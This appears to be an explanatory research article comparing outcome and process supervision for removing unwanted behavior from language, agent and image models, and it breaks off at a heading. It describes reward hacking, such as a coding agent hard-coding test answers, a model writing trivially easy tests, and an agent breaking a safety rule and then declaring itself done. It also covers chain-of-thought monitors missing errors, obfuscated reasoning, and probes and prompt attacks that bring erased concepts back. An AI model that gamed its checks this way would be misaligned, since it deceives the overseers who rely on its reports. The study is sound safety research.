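# Supervising final outputs or intermediate steps to remove unwanted behavior from AI models

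## What is the difference between supervising outcomes and supervising steps?

After an AI model's initial training, developers shape its behavior by scoring what it does and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. They can also make unwanted behavior rarer by scoring it low. The judge that assigns the scores may be a person, a program or another model. In outcome supervision, the judge sees and scores only the final output or result. In process supervision, the judge scores intermediate steps, alone or along with the result. The whole sequence of steps from prompt to final output is called a trajectory.

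Suppose that when a user asks a coding agent for a function and supplies some tests, the agent writes code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answer for each. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports that its own training environment permits this shortcut. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task.

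Suppose a coding agent passes its tests by returning the expected values from a lookup table. An outcome judge that runs those tests gives it full marks, so training strengthens the habit. With a second, hidden set of tests, the judge would catch the failure and score it near zero, but it still couldn't distinguish cheating from an honest bug. A process judge reads the log, where the agent opens the test file, writes in its reasoning that returning the expected values is the quickest route, and then edits the function. The judge can mark down the last two steps and leave the first alone, since good programmers also read the tests. If the agent writes the same lookup table without explaining why, the judge has to read the edits to find anything to mark down.

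### What a step is

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, guided by the prompt, typically over 40 or 50 steps. These steps are computations that contain no words, and reward models built for clean images cannot score half-noisy ones directly. In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the clean image that the noisy image $x_t$ is heading for, $\hat{x}_0(t) = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$, and score that estimate, so the score for an early step is based on a prediction. Early steps settle composition and layout, and late steps fill in texture, because natural images concentrate their energy in coarse structure, which emerges from the noise first.

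A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before its final answer. A step is a piece of that text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that current models use the CoT for serial computation. But models learn to write the CoT, and what they put in it varies with what training has favored or discouraged. A given sentence may carry out part of the computation, describe computation that happens elsewhere in the network, do both, or do neither.

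*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor, meaning a second model that reads reasoning, actions or outputs and flags unwanted behavior, can have the relevant text and still misjudge it. In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. Blocking one internal direction, associated with the reasoning step "identifies a vulnerability," changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while blocking random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is borderline evidence (p = 0.051) that the written step has some connection to the computation behind the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses with access to the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury's exact accuracy was 0.42, below the 0.53 it would have scored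 by always giving the most common grade. Across three reasoning models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

An agent's steps are actions with effects, such as calling tools, editing files or moving objects. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a household example in which an agent must move a peach from the fridge to a soiled plate, and the safety rule is to wipe the plate first and close the fridge afterwards. One of the paper's trained agents put the peach straight onto the dirty plate and declared itself done. Judged by the result alone, the task succeeded, but the agent broke the safety rule through a single choice along the way. The error was largely an omission, which makes step-by-step judging harder because the judge has to know what the agent should have done. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes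 that agent failures often come from missing actions or insufficient evidence rather than from a clearly invalid step.

### Two choices, often merged

Discussions of "process supervision" tend to merge two design decisions. The first is whether the judge reads only the output or also the steps. The second is which steps receive a training signal from the resulting score. The two decisions can vary independently, and image generation has examples of most combinations.

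*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats denoising as a chain of decisions in which the reward is $r(x_0, c)$ for the finished image $x_0$ and prompt $c$, and zero at every earlier step. The update still adjusts all the steps that led to the image. Other methods also score only the final output but send the gradient back through just the last few steps because, as *ImageReFL* (2025) explains, tracing it through the whole chain takes too much computation and memory. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) did this for images, and *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) does it for video with the last four steps. Backpropagating through four steps instead of one raised Diffusion-DRF's overall score from 53.16 to 55.38 and its peak memory from 56 to 75 gigabytes.

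Savani and colleagues, by contrast, score the predicted image at every step and credit each step with the improvement it made, so a step that makes the image worse is penalized even if later steps repair the damage. Lee and colleagues supervise only the action that caused a safety violation. Their method rewinds the environment to that action, gets a safe alternative from the same agent using a critic model's feedback, and trains on the two actions as a pair.

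| | Every step receives a training signal | Only some steps receive one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Judge reads the output only** | Black and colleagues: the finished image's score goes to all denoising steps | *Diffusion-DRF*: the finished video's score reaches the last four denoising steps |
| **Judge reads steps too** | Savani and colleagues: each denoising step gets credit for its own gain | Lee and colleagues: the signal falls on the safety-critical action |

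The columns are not fully separate, because one network carries out all the denoising steps, and a gradient computed from the last four still changes weights that the early steps use. Language models also use the same weights to write the reasoning and the answer, so a reward or penalty on the output can change the reasoning before it. This effect is known as feedback spillover. The rows overlap too. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a partial form of supervision that labels every $k$-th step, ranging from nearly full process supervision at $k = 1$ to outcome supervision when $k$ reaches the length of the trajectory.

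The best evidence that the two decisions come apart is the *MONA* experiment, in which the step scores stay fixed and only their reach varies. Farquhar and colleagues trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model on a task with two steps. First the model writes test cases, which another model scores for being valid and correct, though not for covering the problem. Then it writes code, and the score is the share of its own tests that the code passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action $a$ at step $i$ that maximizes

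$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s_i$ the current state and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. Because the second term counts, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, which bad code could then pass. Its measured reward was high, and its score on held-out, high-quality tests was low. *MONA* sets $\gamma$ to zero. Each step answers only for its own score, and any planning has to come from the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. With exactly the same scores, the model earned less measured reward and did better on the held-out tests.

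Both versions had a judge at every step, so scoring steps was not enough to prevent the hack. The hack depended on whether the second step's payoff could reward a bad first step. Preventing this does not help with the hard-coded answers from the opening example, which Farquhar and colleagues list as a limitation. That cheat takes place inside a single step, so training reinforces it if the judge of that step rewards it.

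### The early comparisons were about accuracy

The safety case for process supervision came before the main experiments. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organization working on AI for reasoning, places systems on a spectrum. At one end are systems that developers tune by how well they perform, and at the other are systems that people trust because each part does an understandable job for a stated reason. The essay argues that nobody can fully specify long-term goals, so outcome-based training relies on proxies that don't distinguish between things being good and things seeming good. As systems improve, they optimize the proxy more strongly, and they will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easiest way to a high score. A system whose parts are each built and checked for their role needs no outcome measure, so there is none to game. Ought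 called this "safety by construction."

The essay acknowledges the weak point, which is that tuning a whole system end to end can nearly always improve a chosen metric but weakens the separate meaning of each part.

The safety argument also depends on being able to split tasks into pieces that are meaningful on their own. A single network's chain of thought may not meet this condition, even if a judge approves every sentence.

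Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches, on grade-school word problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their purest outcome method trained the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Their simplest process method trained the model to imitate full human solutions. Final-answer error was similar, at 23.5% for the outcome method and 22.3% for the process method. But the trace error, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step, was 19.8% for the outcome method and 11.4% for the process method. In one such solution, the model asserted that "there are 2 days in a day" and then correctly multiplied by two.

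Trace error fell when reward models, which learn to predict a judge's labels, were added to pick the best of many samples. It dropped to 12.4% for the outcome method and to 3.8% for the best model that learned from step-level rewards. These figures are noisy, and the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to see a mistake, or 22.8% if one was enough. The starting point also mattered, since a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers reached 3.7%. Reward models trained only on final-answer labels agreed more with the human step labels (85%) than with the labels they had trained on (77%). This suggests that, in arithmetic, it is easier to predict whether an answer is correct by checking the steps.

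In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder, competition-style problems and used far more data, with about 800,000 human labels on single steps. Labelers stopped at the first mistake, so that the only extra information process supervision gave over outcome supervision was the mistake's location. The process-supervised reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. When this model chose among many sampled solutions to each problem, its choices were correct for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. On recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome-supervised reward model. The two large models had trained on different data, but a smaller experiment with identical data also favored process supervision.

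Lightman and colleagues trained only the model that chose among solutions. They did not change the model that wrote the solutions, so it kept producing wrong ones at the same rate. OpenAI's summary, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes the method as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning," which wrongly suggests that the model writing the solutions learned from those rewards.

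Outcome rewards then became the usual choice for training reasoning models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek dropped process reward models when it built R1 because general reasoning doesn't divide into obvious steps, judging whether a step is correct is hard, and using a learned judge invites reward hacking.

These comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't settle whether either kind of supervision removes unwanted behavior. A wrong step in a mathematical solution usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also discourages wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues expected this to hold less well in other domains, because unwanted behavior can raise the score. For example, manipulating users may increase the satisfaction they report. Accuracy is also an average over ordinary test questions, but a behavior that has been removed must also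 be absent in conditions the test may never include.

### Suppressed or removed

A behavior is suppressed if it no longer appears in ordinary use, even if the model is still capable of it. Any ability that remains is called residual capability. A behavior is removed if it does not return under other inputs, other starting points or light retraining. If the coding agent now solves its problems honestly, it may have lost the habit of cheating, or it may have learned to avoid cheating only in tasks that look like the training tasks.

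Clean outputs are consistent with both explanations. If 3,000 samples contain no cheating, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 0.1% for prompts drawn the same way, but this gives no limit for other kinds of prompts. Much depends on coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible states training visited and scored. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a probe, which tests for residual capability by changing the inputs, the starting point or the sampling. A tester might start an image generator partway through denoising, write the first lines of a model's reasoning for it, or place an agent in a half-finished task. Clean reasoning is no more conclusive than clean output, because a model can keep the behavior but stop mentioning it (obfuscation).

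Research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest, has run into the same problem. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing information from a model's parameters from suppressing it in the outputs, and argues that removal does not guarantee suppression. A model that never trained on a picture of Spiderman might still draw something like him by generalizing from other material. Conversely, an output filter can suppress information but leaves the parameters unchanged. The paper's standard for removal is retraining without the offending data. That works for a document but has no clear equivalent for a habit like gaming tests, because no particular set of files contains the habit.

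Researchers also disagree about what separates removal from suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses "true forgetting" only when the information is absent from both the model's outputs and its internal representations, and classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioral suppression. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased once no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if light finetuning can partly restore it. Under the definition of removal given above, a capability that returns after light finetuning was only suppressed.

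## How does a reward on the final result change the steps before it?

A reward on the final result changes the earlier steps because the training update applies the same score to every choice in the run. The usual method for this is the policy gradient. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that training tries to raise, which is the average score over the model's own runs:

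$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\tau$ for a trajectory, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability and $R(\tau)$ for its score. Nobody can sum over all possible trajectories, so the derivation uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient into an average over sampled runs. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the model's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm makes it a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on the weights. What remains is

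$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model takes step $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In words: run the model, score the result, and shift the weights to make each step of that run more likely in proportion to the final score. A negative score makes them less likely. The multiplier is the same for every step, whether or not the step was any good.

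Black and colleagues apply this formula to image generators, where $s_t$ is the current noisy image and $a_t$ is the slightly cleaner image the model makes from it. For a reasoning model, each token is a step, so a score based on the answer alone also multiplies the terms for the reasoning tokens. This is one way feedback spillover can happen.

In a single run this is crude. If a coding agent reads the tests and then writes a lookup table, a penalty on the result discourages the reading as much as the cheating. But the agent also reads the tests before writing honest fixes, and those runs push the other way. Averaged over many runs, the push on a step depends on its advantage,

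$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t),$$

where $Q$ is the average future score after taking that step and $V$ is the average from the same state over all the steps the model might take. So training reinforces a step for what usually follows it, compared with the alternatives. A harmless step that tends to precede misbehavior becomes rarer, and a harmful step that tends to raise the final score becomes more common.

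A widely used algorithm, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), estimates this comparison by sampling several answers to the same prompt. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, give the weight on every token of an answer as that answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight answers score 1 and the eighth scores 0. Every token of the failed answer then gets a weight of about −2.65, and every token of the others about +0.38. If all eight score the same, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

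### When each step has its own score

With a score $r_t$ on each step, the multiplier can differ from step to step. The standard replacement for $R(\tau)$ is the reward-to-go,

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k,$$

which counts only the scores from step $t$ onward, since a step can't affect what came before it. If the only reward arrives at the end and there is no discount ($\gamma = 1$), $G_t$ equals the final score at every step and nothing has changed. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes GRPO in both forms, gives each token the answer's normalized reward under outcome supervision, and the sum of the normalized rewards from the following steps under process supervision.

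Summing forward has an odd effect on the coding agent. Say a step judge gives 0 for reading the tests, −1 for planning the lookup table and −1 for writing it. Before any normalization or baseline, the multipliers are:

| | Reads the tests | Plans the lookup table | Writes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **One final score of −1** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Step scores, summed forward** | −2 | −2 | −1 |
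| **Step scores, no credit passed back** | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The judge found nothing wrong with reading the tests, yet in the middle row that step gets a larger penalty than writing the lookup table. Subtracting a baseline corrects this on average, but not in each run. In the bottom row, $\gamma$ is zero, as in the *MONA* experiment, so reading the tests is not penalized, but useful preparation is never rewarded either.

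Step scores can be computed from final results, without a judge who reads the steps. Singh and colleagues tested a Monte-Carlo reward, which cuts an answer at five places, samples four continuations from each cut, and checks how many end correctly. A segment's score is the change in that success rate between its start and its end. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward scored 1.5 percentage points higher on mathematics problems than one trained with outcome-only GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With equal tokens, the Monte-Carlo version made 50 updates while outcome-only GRPO made 584, and the Monte-Carlo version finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points behind.

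Giving the step scores more weight did not help. In a separate set of runs, training that weighted them heavily ended 12.4 points below outcome-only training after the same number of updates, even though its updates stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate of the right direction. Singh and colleagues found signs consistent with over-optimization of the reward.

A reward on the final result can also act as a reward on intermediate steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, outcome-only GRPO is equivalent to training with an implicit Monte Carlo step reward. Intuitively, when several answers in a group begin with the same tokens, each answer's score contributes to the update on those tokens, so the total update reflects how well those answers did on average.

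### States that training rarely visits

Both kinds of update use only the runs sampled in training, so a state that those runs rarely reach gets little direct training. Suppose that a model enters a certain intermediate state in 1 of 1,000 runs and misbehaves there 90% of the time. The measured rate of misbehavior would be 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09%, and a test of 1,000 ordinary runs would find no misbehavior about 41% of the time. In 10,000 training runs, the model would reach the state about ten times and misbehave in about nine of them. If neither those few visits nor training on other states changes what the model does there, a user who starts the model in that state will still see misbehavior 90% of the time.

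Step scores collected on the same runs have the same gap. If each run has 50 steps, the judge supplies 500,000 labels instead of 10,000, but still only about ten for the state that matters. Those ten are more precise than labels on the final result because they identify the bad step itself.

GRPO makes rare misbehavior even harder to reach. If the score depends only on whether the model misbehaved, about one in 140 groups of eight runs contains misbehavior, and the other groups produce no update. Step scores that take a lot of compute can make rare states harder still to reach by reducing the number of training runs. At 64 answers per update, outcome-only training in Singh and colleagues' comparison used about 37,000 runs over 584 updates, while training with the Monte-Carlo reward used 3,200 over 50 updates. A state that turns up once in 1,000 runs would appear about 37 times in the first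 case and three times in the second. The discarded continuations might enter that state too, but the model doesn't train on them. A judge that reads existing steps doesn't reduce the number of runs in this way.

Outcome penalties have a further problem when the model's own choices lead it into the state, because training can lower the measured rate of misbehavior either by making the model behave better there or by making it go there less often. Let $p$ be the chance of entering the state and $q$ the chance of misbehaving once inside, and suppose that training adjusts the log-odds of each separately. The gradient of the misbehavior rate $pq$ is $p(1-p)q$ with respect to the log-odds of entering and $pq(1-q)$ with respect to the log-odds of misbehaving once inside. With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.9$, these are about 0.0009 and 0.00009, so the training signal to avoid the state is about ten times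 as strong as the signal to behave well in it.

In this toy model, following the exact gradient until $q$ has fallen from 90% to 80% makes the state about 330 times rarer. The measured rate of misbehavior would then be roughly 1 in 400,000 runs, but a user who starts the model in the state would still see it four times out of five. A penalty on the bad step alone, with no credit passed back to earlier steps, would push only on $q$, and by the same 0.00009, because it also acts only when the model visits the state. The toy model leaves out that real networks share weights between states, so training in other states may also change behavior in this one.

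Changing where runs begin does fix coverage. Ten thousand runs started in the rare state would contain about 9,000 cases of misbehavior, so even a judge of final results would have many examples to score. The household-agent method described earlier uses this kind of restart, rewinding the environment to the unsafe action, and also scores individual steps, so its gains can't all come from the finer scoring.

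### How much harder is it to learn from outcomes?

A common argument for process supervision is that a final score contains too little information to show which steps were at fault. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this matters less than it seems. They consider a fixed set of recorded trajectories, each labeled only with its total reward. Their method fits a score for every step so that the scores add up to the recorded totals, and then trains on the fitted scores as though a judge had supplied them. For any policy $\pi$ (a way of choosing steps), the error in its estimated average reward is at most on the order of

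$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. Coverage enters through

$$C(\pi) = \max_{t}\, \sup_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_t(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}_t(s,a)},$$

the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes a step in some state and how often the recorded data contain it. Learning from step scores usually needs this kind of coverage as well. Given that coverage, outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

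The result is surprising because errors in the fitted scores could cancel. A score might be too high early in a run and too low later, and the total would still match. The proof relies on different runs passing through the same state. If many routes lead into a state and many lead out, an error on the way in can't cancel the error on the way out for every combination unless it is nearly the same on all the routes. Such an error also does little harm under a new policy.

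Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, later calculated how much more data outcome labels require than step labels. For a run of $H$ steps, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories with outcome labels, while the known lower bound for step labels is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ means about fifty times as many trajectories for a fifty-step run in the worst case, but not the exponential increase that people had feared.

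The theorem is less useful for removing unwanted behavior than its main result suggests. It applies to average reward from a fixed starting point, so it doesn't cover the user who starts the model midway. Extending the bound to that user would require a coverage ratio of at least 1,000 (1 ÷ 0.001), and so at least 1,000 times as much data for the same guarantee. If the data never include the state where that user starts, the ratio is infinite. Rare failures also barely change the average. If each case of misbehavior lowers the reward by one point, a rate of 0.09% lowers the average by 0.0009. Because errors shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, detecting a difference that small would take over a million runs, even before accounting for the other factors.

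Coverage is weakest for language models. When each state consists of all the text so far, two different routes never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that step-level coverage then essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories, which can be exponentially worse. A half-denoised image doesn't record the steps that produced it, so the theorem's assumptions fit image generators more naturally.

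The theorem also assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards. The goal "no misbehavior at any step" is a product instead, because one failure makes the whole run fail. For goals of this kind, Ren and Xie prove that learning from outcomes can take on the order of $2^H$ trajectories even when coverage is good. For example, suppose a task has twenty steps with two options each, only one of them acceptable, and the recorded runs choose at random. About one run in a million passes, and all the others get the same failing label. With a label on every step, a single run would reveal all twenty right choices. This is a worst case, and a model that already behaves well at most steps will pass far more often. But the objective is close to what a safety team wants, and step labels have a provable advantage for it.

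Jia and colleagues cover only data recorded in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies models that gather their own data as they learn, and again finds that outcome and step rewards are nearly equivalent under a coverage condition. It also constructs two-step problems that are easy with step rewards but, with outcome rewards, require a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters. The paper also shows that a learner that first fits a reward model and then explores according to it can get stuck in regions where it never collects informative data, so that in the worst case no number of runs is enough.

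### When step scores change the best behavior

So far the step scores have been consistent with the final result. In practice a judge scores steps by some local standard, such as apparent progress, and maximizing those scores may lead somewhere else. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state exactly when this happens. For each history $h$, meaning everything the agent has done and seen so far, let $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the set of next actions that allow the best expected final outcome, and $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{step}}(h)$ the set that allow the highest total of step scores. Every policy that is best by the step scores is also best by the outcome if and only if

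$$\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{step}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{at every history } h.$$

For example, an agent might either read an error log first or edit the code at once. Reading first is better because the finished code then works 90% of the time, compared with 40% if the agent edits first. A judge of visible progress gives 0 for reading and 0.3 for editing, then 1 at the end if the code works. If the later score is multiplied by a discount $\beta$, reading is worth $0.9\beta$ and editing is worth $0.3 + 0.4\beta$. Editing is worth more when $\beta$ is below 0.6, which violates the condition. At $\beta = 0$, for instance, editing is worth 0.3 and reading 0. Reading is worth more when $\beta$ is above 0.6, and with no discount ($\beta = 1$) it is worth 0.9 to editing's 0.7. A tie at exactly 0.6 also violates the condition, because training may settle on either action.

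Wu and colleagues found this pattern in trained models. Their agents had to identify a hidden target by paying for tools that return noisy evidence, and the task was simple enough to compute the best policy exactly. Agents trained on the final outcome behaved most like that policy, while agents trained on one-step progress behaved most like a rule that looks only one query ahead. As each step received more of the later credit, the learned behavior shifted and violations of the condition became less common, disappearing from the test histories at a discount between 0.90 and 0.95. The contrast between outcome and one-step training also appeared in a small pretrained language model that used tools described in ordinary prose.

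The condition must hold for every history, including rare ones. Wu and colleagues searched for histories where the candidate policies disagreed, because ordinary runs may miss them. A step judge can therefore seem harmless in routine testing but still teach the model the wrong choice in a state that few runs reach.

Some step rewards leave the best actions unchanged by design. Potential-based shaping assigns each history a value $\Phi$ and adds $\beta\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$ to the reward at step $t$. Over a run, these terms cancel except for the starting value, which no action can change. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy also works as a step reward. The $Q$-function doesn't always work, because rewarding each step by its $Q$-value counts the same future success again at every step. In one constructed case, the resulting policy loses at least a third of the maximum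 reward.

Preserving the best outcome is only desirable if the outcome score is right. Suppose the final tests give full marks to both an honest fix and a lookup table. Both are then among the best actions, and a step judge can favor the honest fix without breaking the condition. Shaping can't, because it leaves ties unchanged. If the task is hard enough that honest attempts pass 60% of the time and the lookup table always passes, the lookup table is the only best action. Any step score that meets the condition then preserves the cheat. Training it away requires step scores that outweigh the reward on the final result.

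## Does an image generator still hold a removed concept partway through denoising?

Image generators can be tested directly for whether training removed a behavior or only made the model avoid it. The original model makes the first few denoising steps of a picture, and the retrained model finishes it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* on seven methods for erasing a concept, such as a church or a golf ball, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With one well-known method, the erased object appeared in 3.6% of images from ordinary prompts, but in 54.8% when the original model had made the first 10 of 50 steps.

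The method trains on single denoising steps and never scores a finished image, so this result doesn't show that outcome supervision cleans up final images while leaving intermediate steps untouched.

### Denoising and guidance

To train a diffusion model, developers add a known amount of random noise to a real image and have a network predict that noise. If $x_t$ is the noisy image, $c$ its caption, $t$ the noise level and $\epsilon$ the noise they added, the loss is

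$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2.$$

Each training example covers one noise level, so the network never runs a whole denoising trajectory during training. To make a new image, it predicts the noise at each step and removes part of it. Stable Diffusion, the open family of models used in nearly all the experiments below, does this on a compressed version of the image.

The prompt enters through guidance. At each step the sampler runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two predictions:

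$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big].$$

The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes. A guidance scale $\alpha$ above 1 exaggerates this difference, and 7.5 is a common setting.

### Erasing a concept one step at a time

Retraining an image generator without the unwanted content takes a lot of computation and works poorly. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, note that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the retrained model still generated 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), edits an existing model and needs only the name of the concept to be removed.

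ESD aims for a new distribution of images,

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

The numerator is how likely the original model was to produce image $x$. The denominator is how strongly that model associates $x$ with the concept $c$, so an image that clearly shows the concept becomes much less likely, while the probability of an image with no trace of it falls little. The exponent $\eta$ sets how strongly the concept is suppressed.

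Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, but a diffusion model only needs the gradient of their logarithm, and its noise predictions supply that. By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid x) = P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. After taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to $x$, the $P(c)$ term disappears, since it doesn't depend on the image. Writing each remaining gradient as a noise prediction gives the training target:

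$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, t)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the original model's prediction with no prompt. The bracket, as in the guidance formula, is the difference that the concept's name makes to the prediction. Here it is subtracted, so ESD trains the new model to respond to "Van Gogh" by moving its prediction away from Van Gogh.

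Suppose training hits this target exactly with $\eta = 1$ and leaves the prediction without a prompt unchanged. The guidance formula then gives a push of $-\alpha$ times the bracket, instead of the original model's $+\alpha$, so the edited model moves away from the concept as strongly as the original moved toward it. To do this, it has to compute what the concept would look like at that stage of denoising, so the target by itself does not train the network to lose this information.

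In each update, ESD runs the model being trained partway through denoising with the concept as the prompt, which produces a half-finished image $x_t$. A frozen copy of the original model makes its two predictions for that image, and ESD trains the new model to match their combination. Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 of these updates, using one image in each. This is process supervision as described in earlier sections, except that the frozen copy supplies a complete target for each step, whereas a judge would supply a score.

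The method has two main versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt's text enters the network, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity better, because prompts can produce nudity without mentioning it. Gandikota and colleagues write that the edit "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights." This is true of a user who tries to switch off a filter, because the method doesn't use one, but it doesn't hold against the probes described below.

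Most later erasure methods also target individual denoising steps. The loss in *CoreUnlearn* (2026) has one term that matches the model's prediction for the unwanted concept at timestep $t$ to the original model's prediction for a substitute, and another that penalizes changes to its predictions for other concepts. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the network's attention to the part of the image that shows the concept, again at single timesteps. Some methods skip training and solve for new cross-attention weights directly. These also change how each step responds to a prompt, without checking the final image.

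### Scoring only the finished image

A smaller, newer group of methods uses outcome supervision. They build on Black and colleagues' approach, which applies the finished image's score to every denoising step.

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) generates images from a short list of prompts such as "nudity" and "naked" and passes each image to a classifier. The safety part of the reward adds the classifier's "neutral" score and subtracts twice its "porn" score. A second part compares the image with a cleaned-up version of its caption and with the phrase "a photo of person wearing cloth", so that the model doesn't learn to produce arbitrary safe pictures. This reward alone removed nudity slowly and incompletely, so Han and Li added a small trainable layer that alters the last four tokens of the prompt. With that layer, a nudity detector found 38 exposed body parts in images from the 4,703 prompts,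 down from 810 for the unedited model.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to reward an image generator for how well each image matches its prompt. If the prompt is unsafe, the method first shifts the prompt's numerical representation in a safer direction, so the model gets the highest reward by drawing a safe version of the request. Detections fell from 646 to 15 in one variant and to 31 in another. The second variant did much better on other kinds of harm, cutting the overall rate of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 18.1%, compared with 33.4% for the first.

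The results depend heavily on the choice of score. When Kumar and colleagues instead penalized any match with an unsafe prompt, the average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but image quality got much worse. FID, which measures how far a set of images departs from a reference set (lower is better), rose from 91 to 167. Their preferred reward brought the unsafe score down to 0.002 with an FID of 99. A score that checks only for nudity will also favor ruined images, because they contain no nudity.

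*Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network, a critic, that predicts the finished image's score from each partly denoised image. The update for each step uses the actual final score minus this prediction, which is an estimate of the step's advantage. The method still supervises outcomes, though it resembles process supervision, because the critic only predicts the final score. Subtracting the prediction makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, so the goal is still a good score for the finished image.

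The critic-guided model produced no nudity on 142 test prompts, and an automated attack that rewrote the prompts succeeded 9.7% of the time. ESD produced nudity on 20.4% of the prompts, and the attack succeeded 76.1% of the time. The critic-guided model's advantage can't be credited to outcome supervision, because two older methods that don't use a finished-image reward did slightly better under attack, at 2.1% and 7.0%. Small gaps between papers also mean little here, since the three studies count 646, 743 and 810 detections for the same unedited model on nominally the same benchmark.

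### Is there a controlled comparison?

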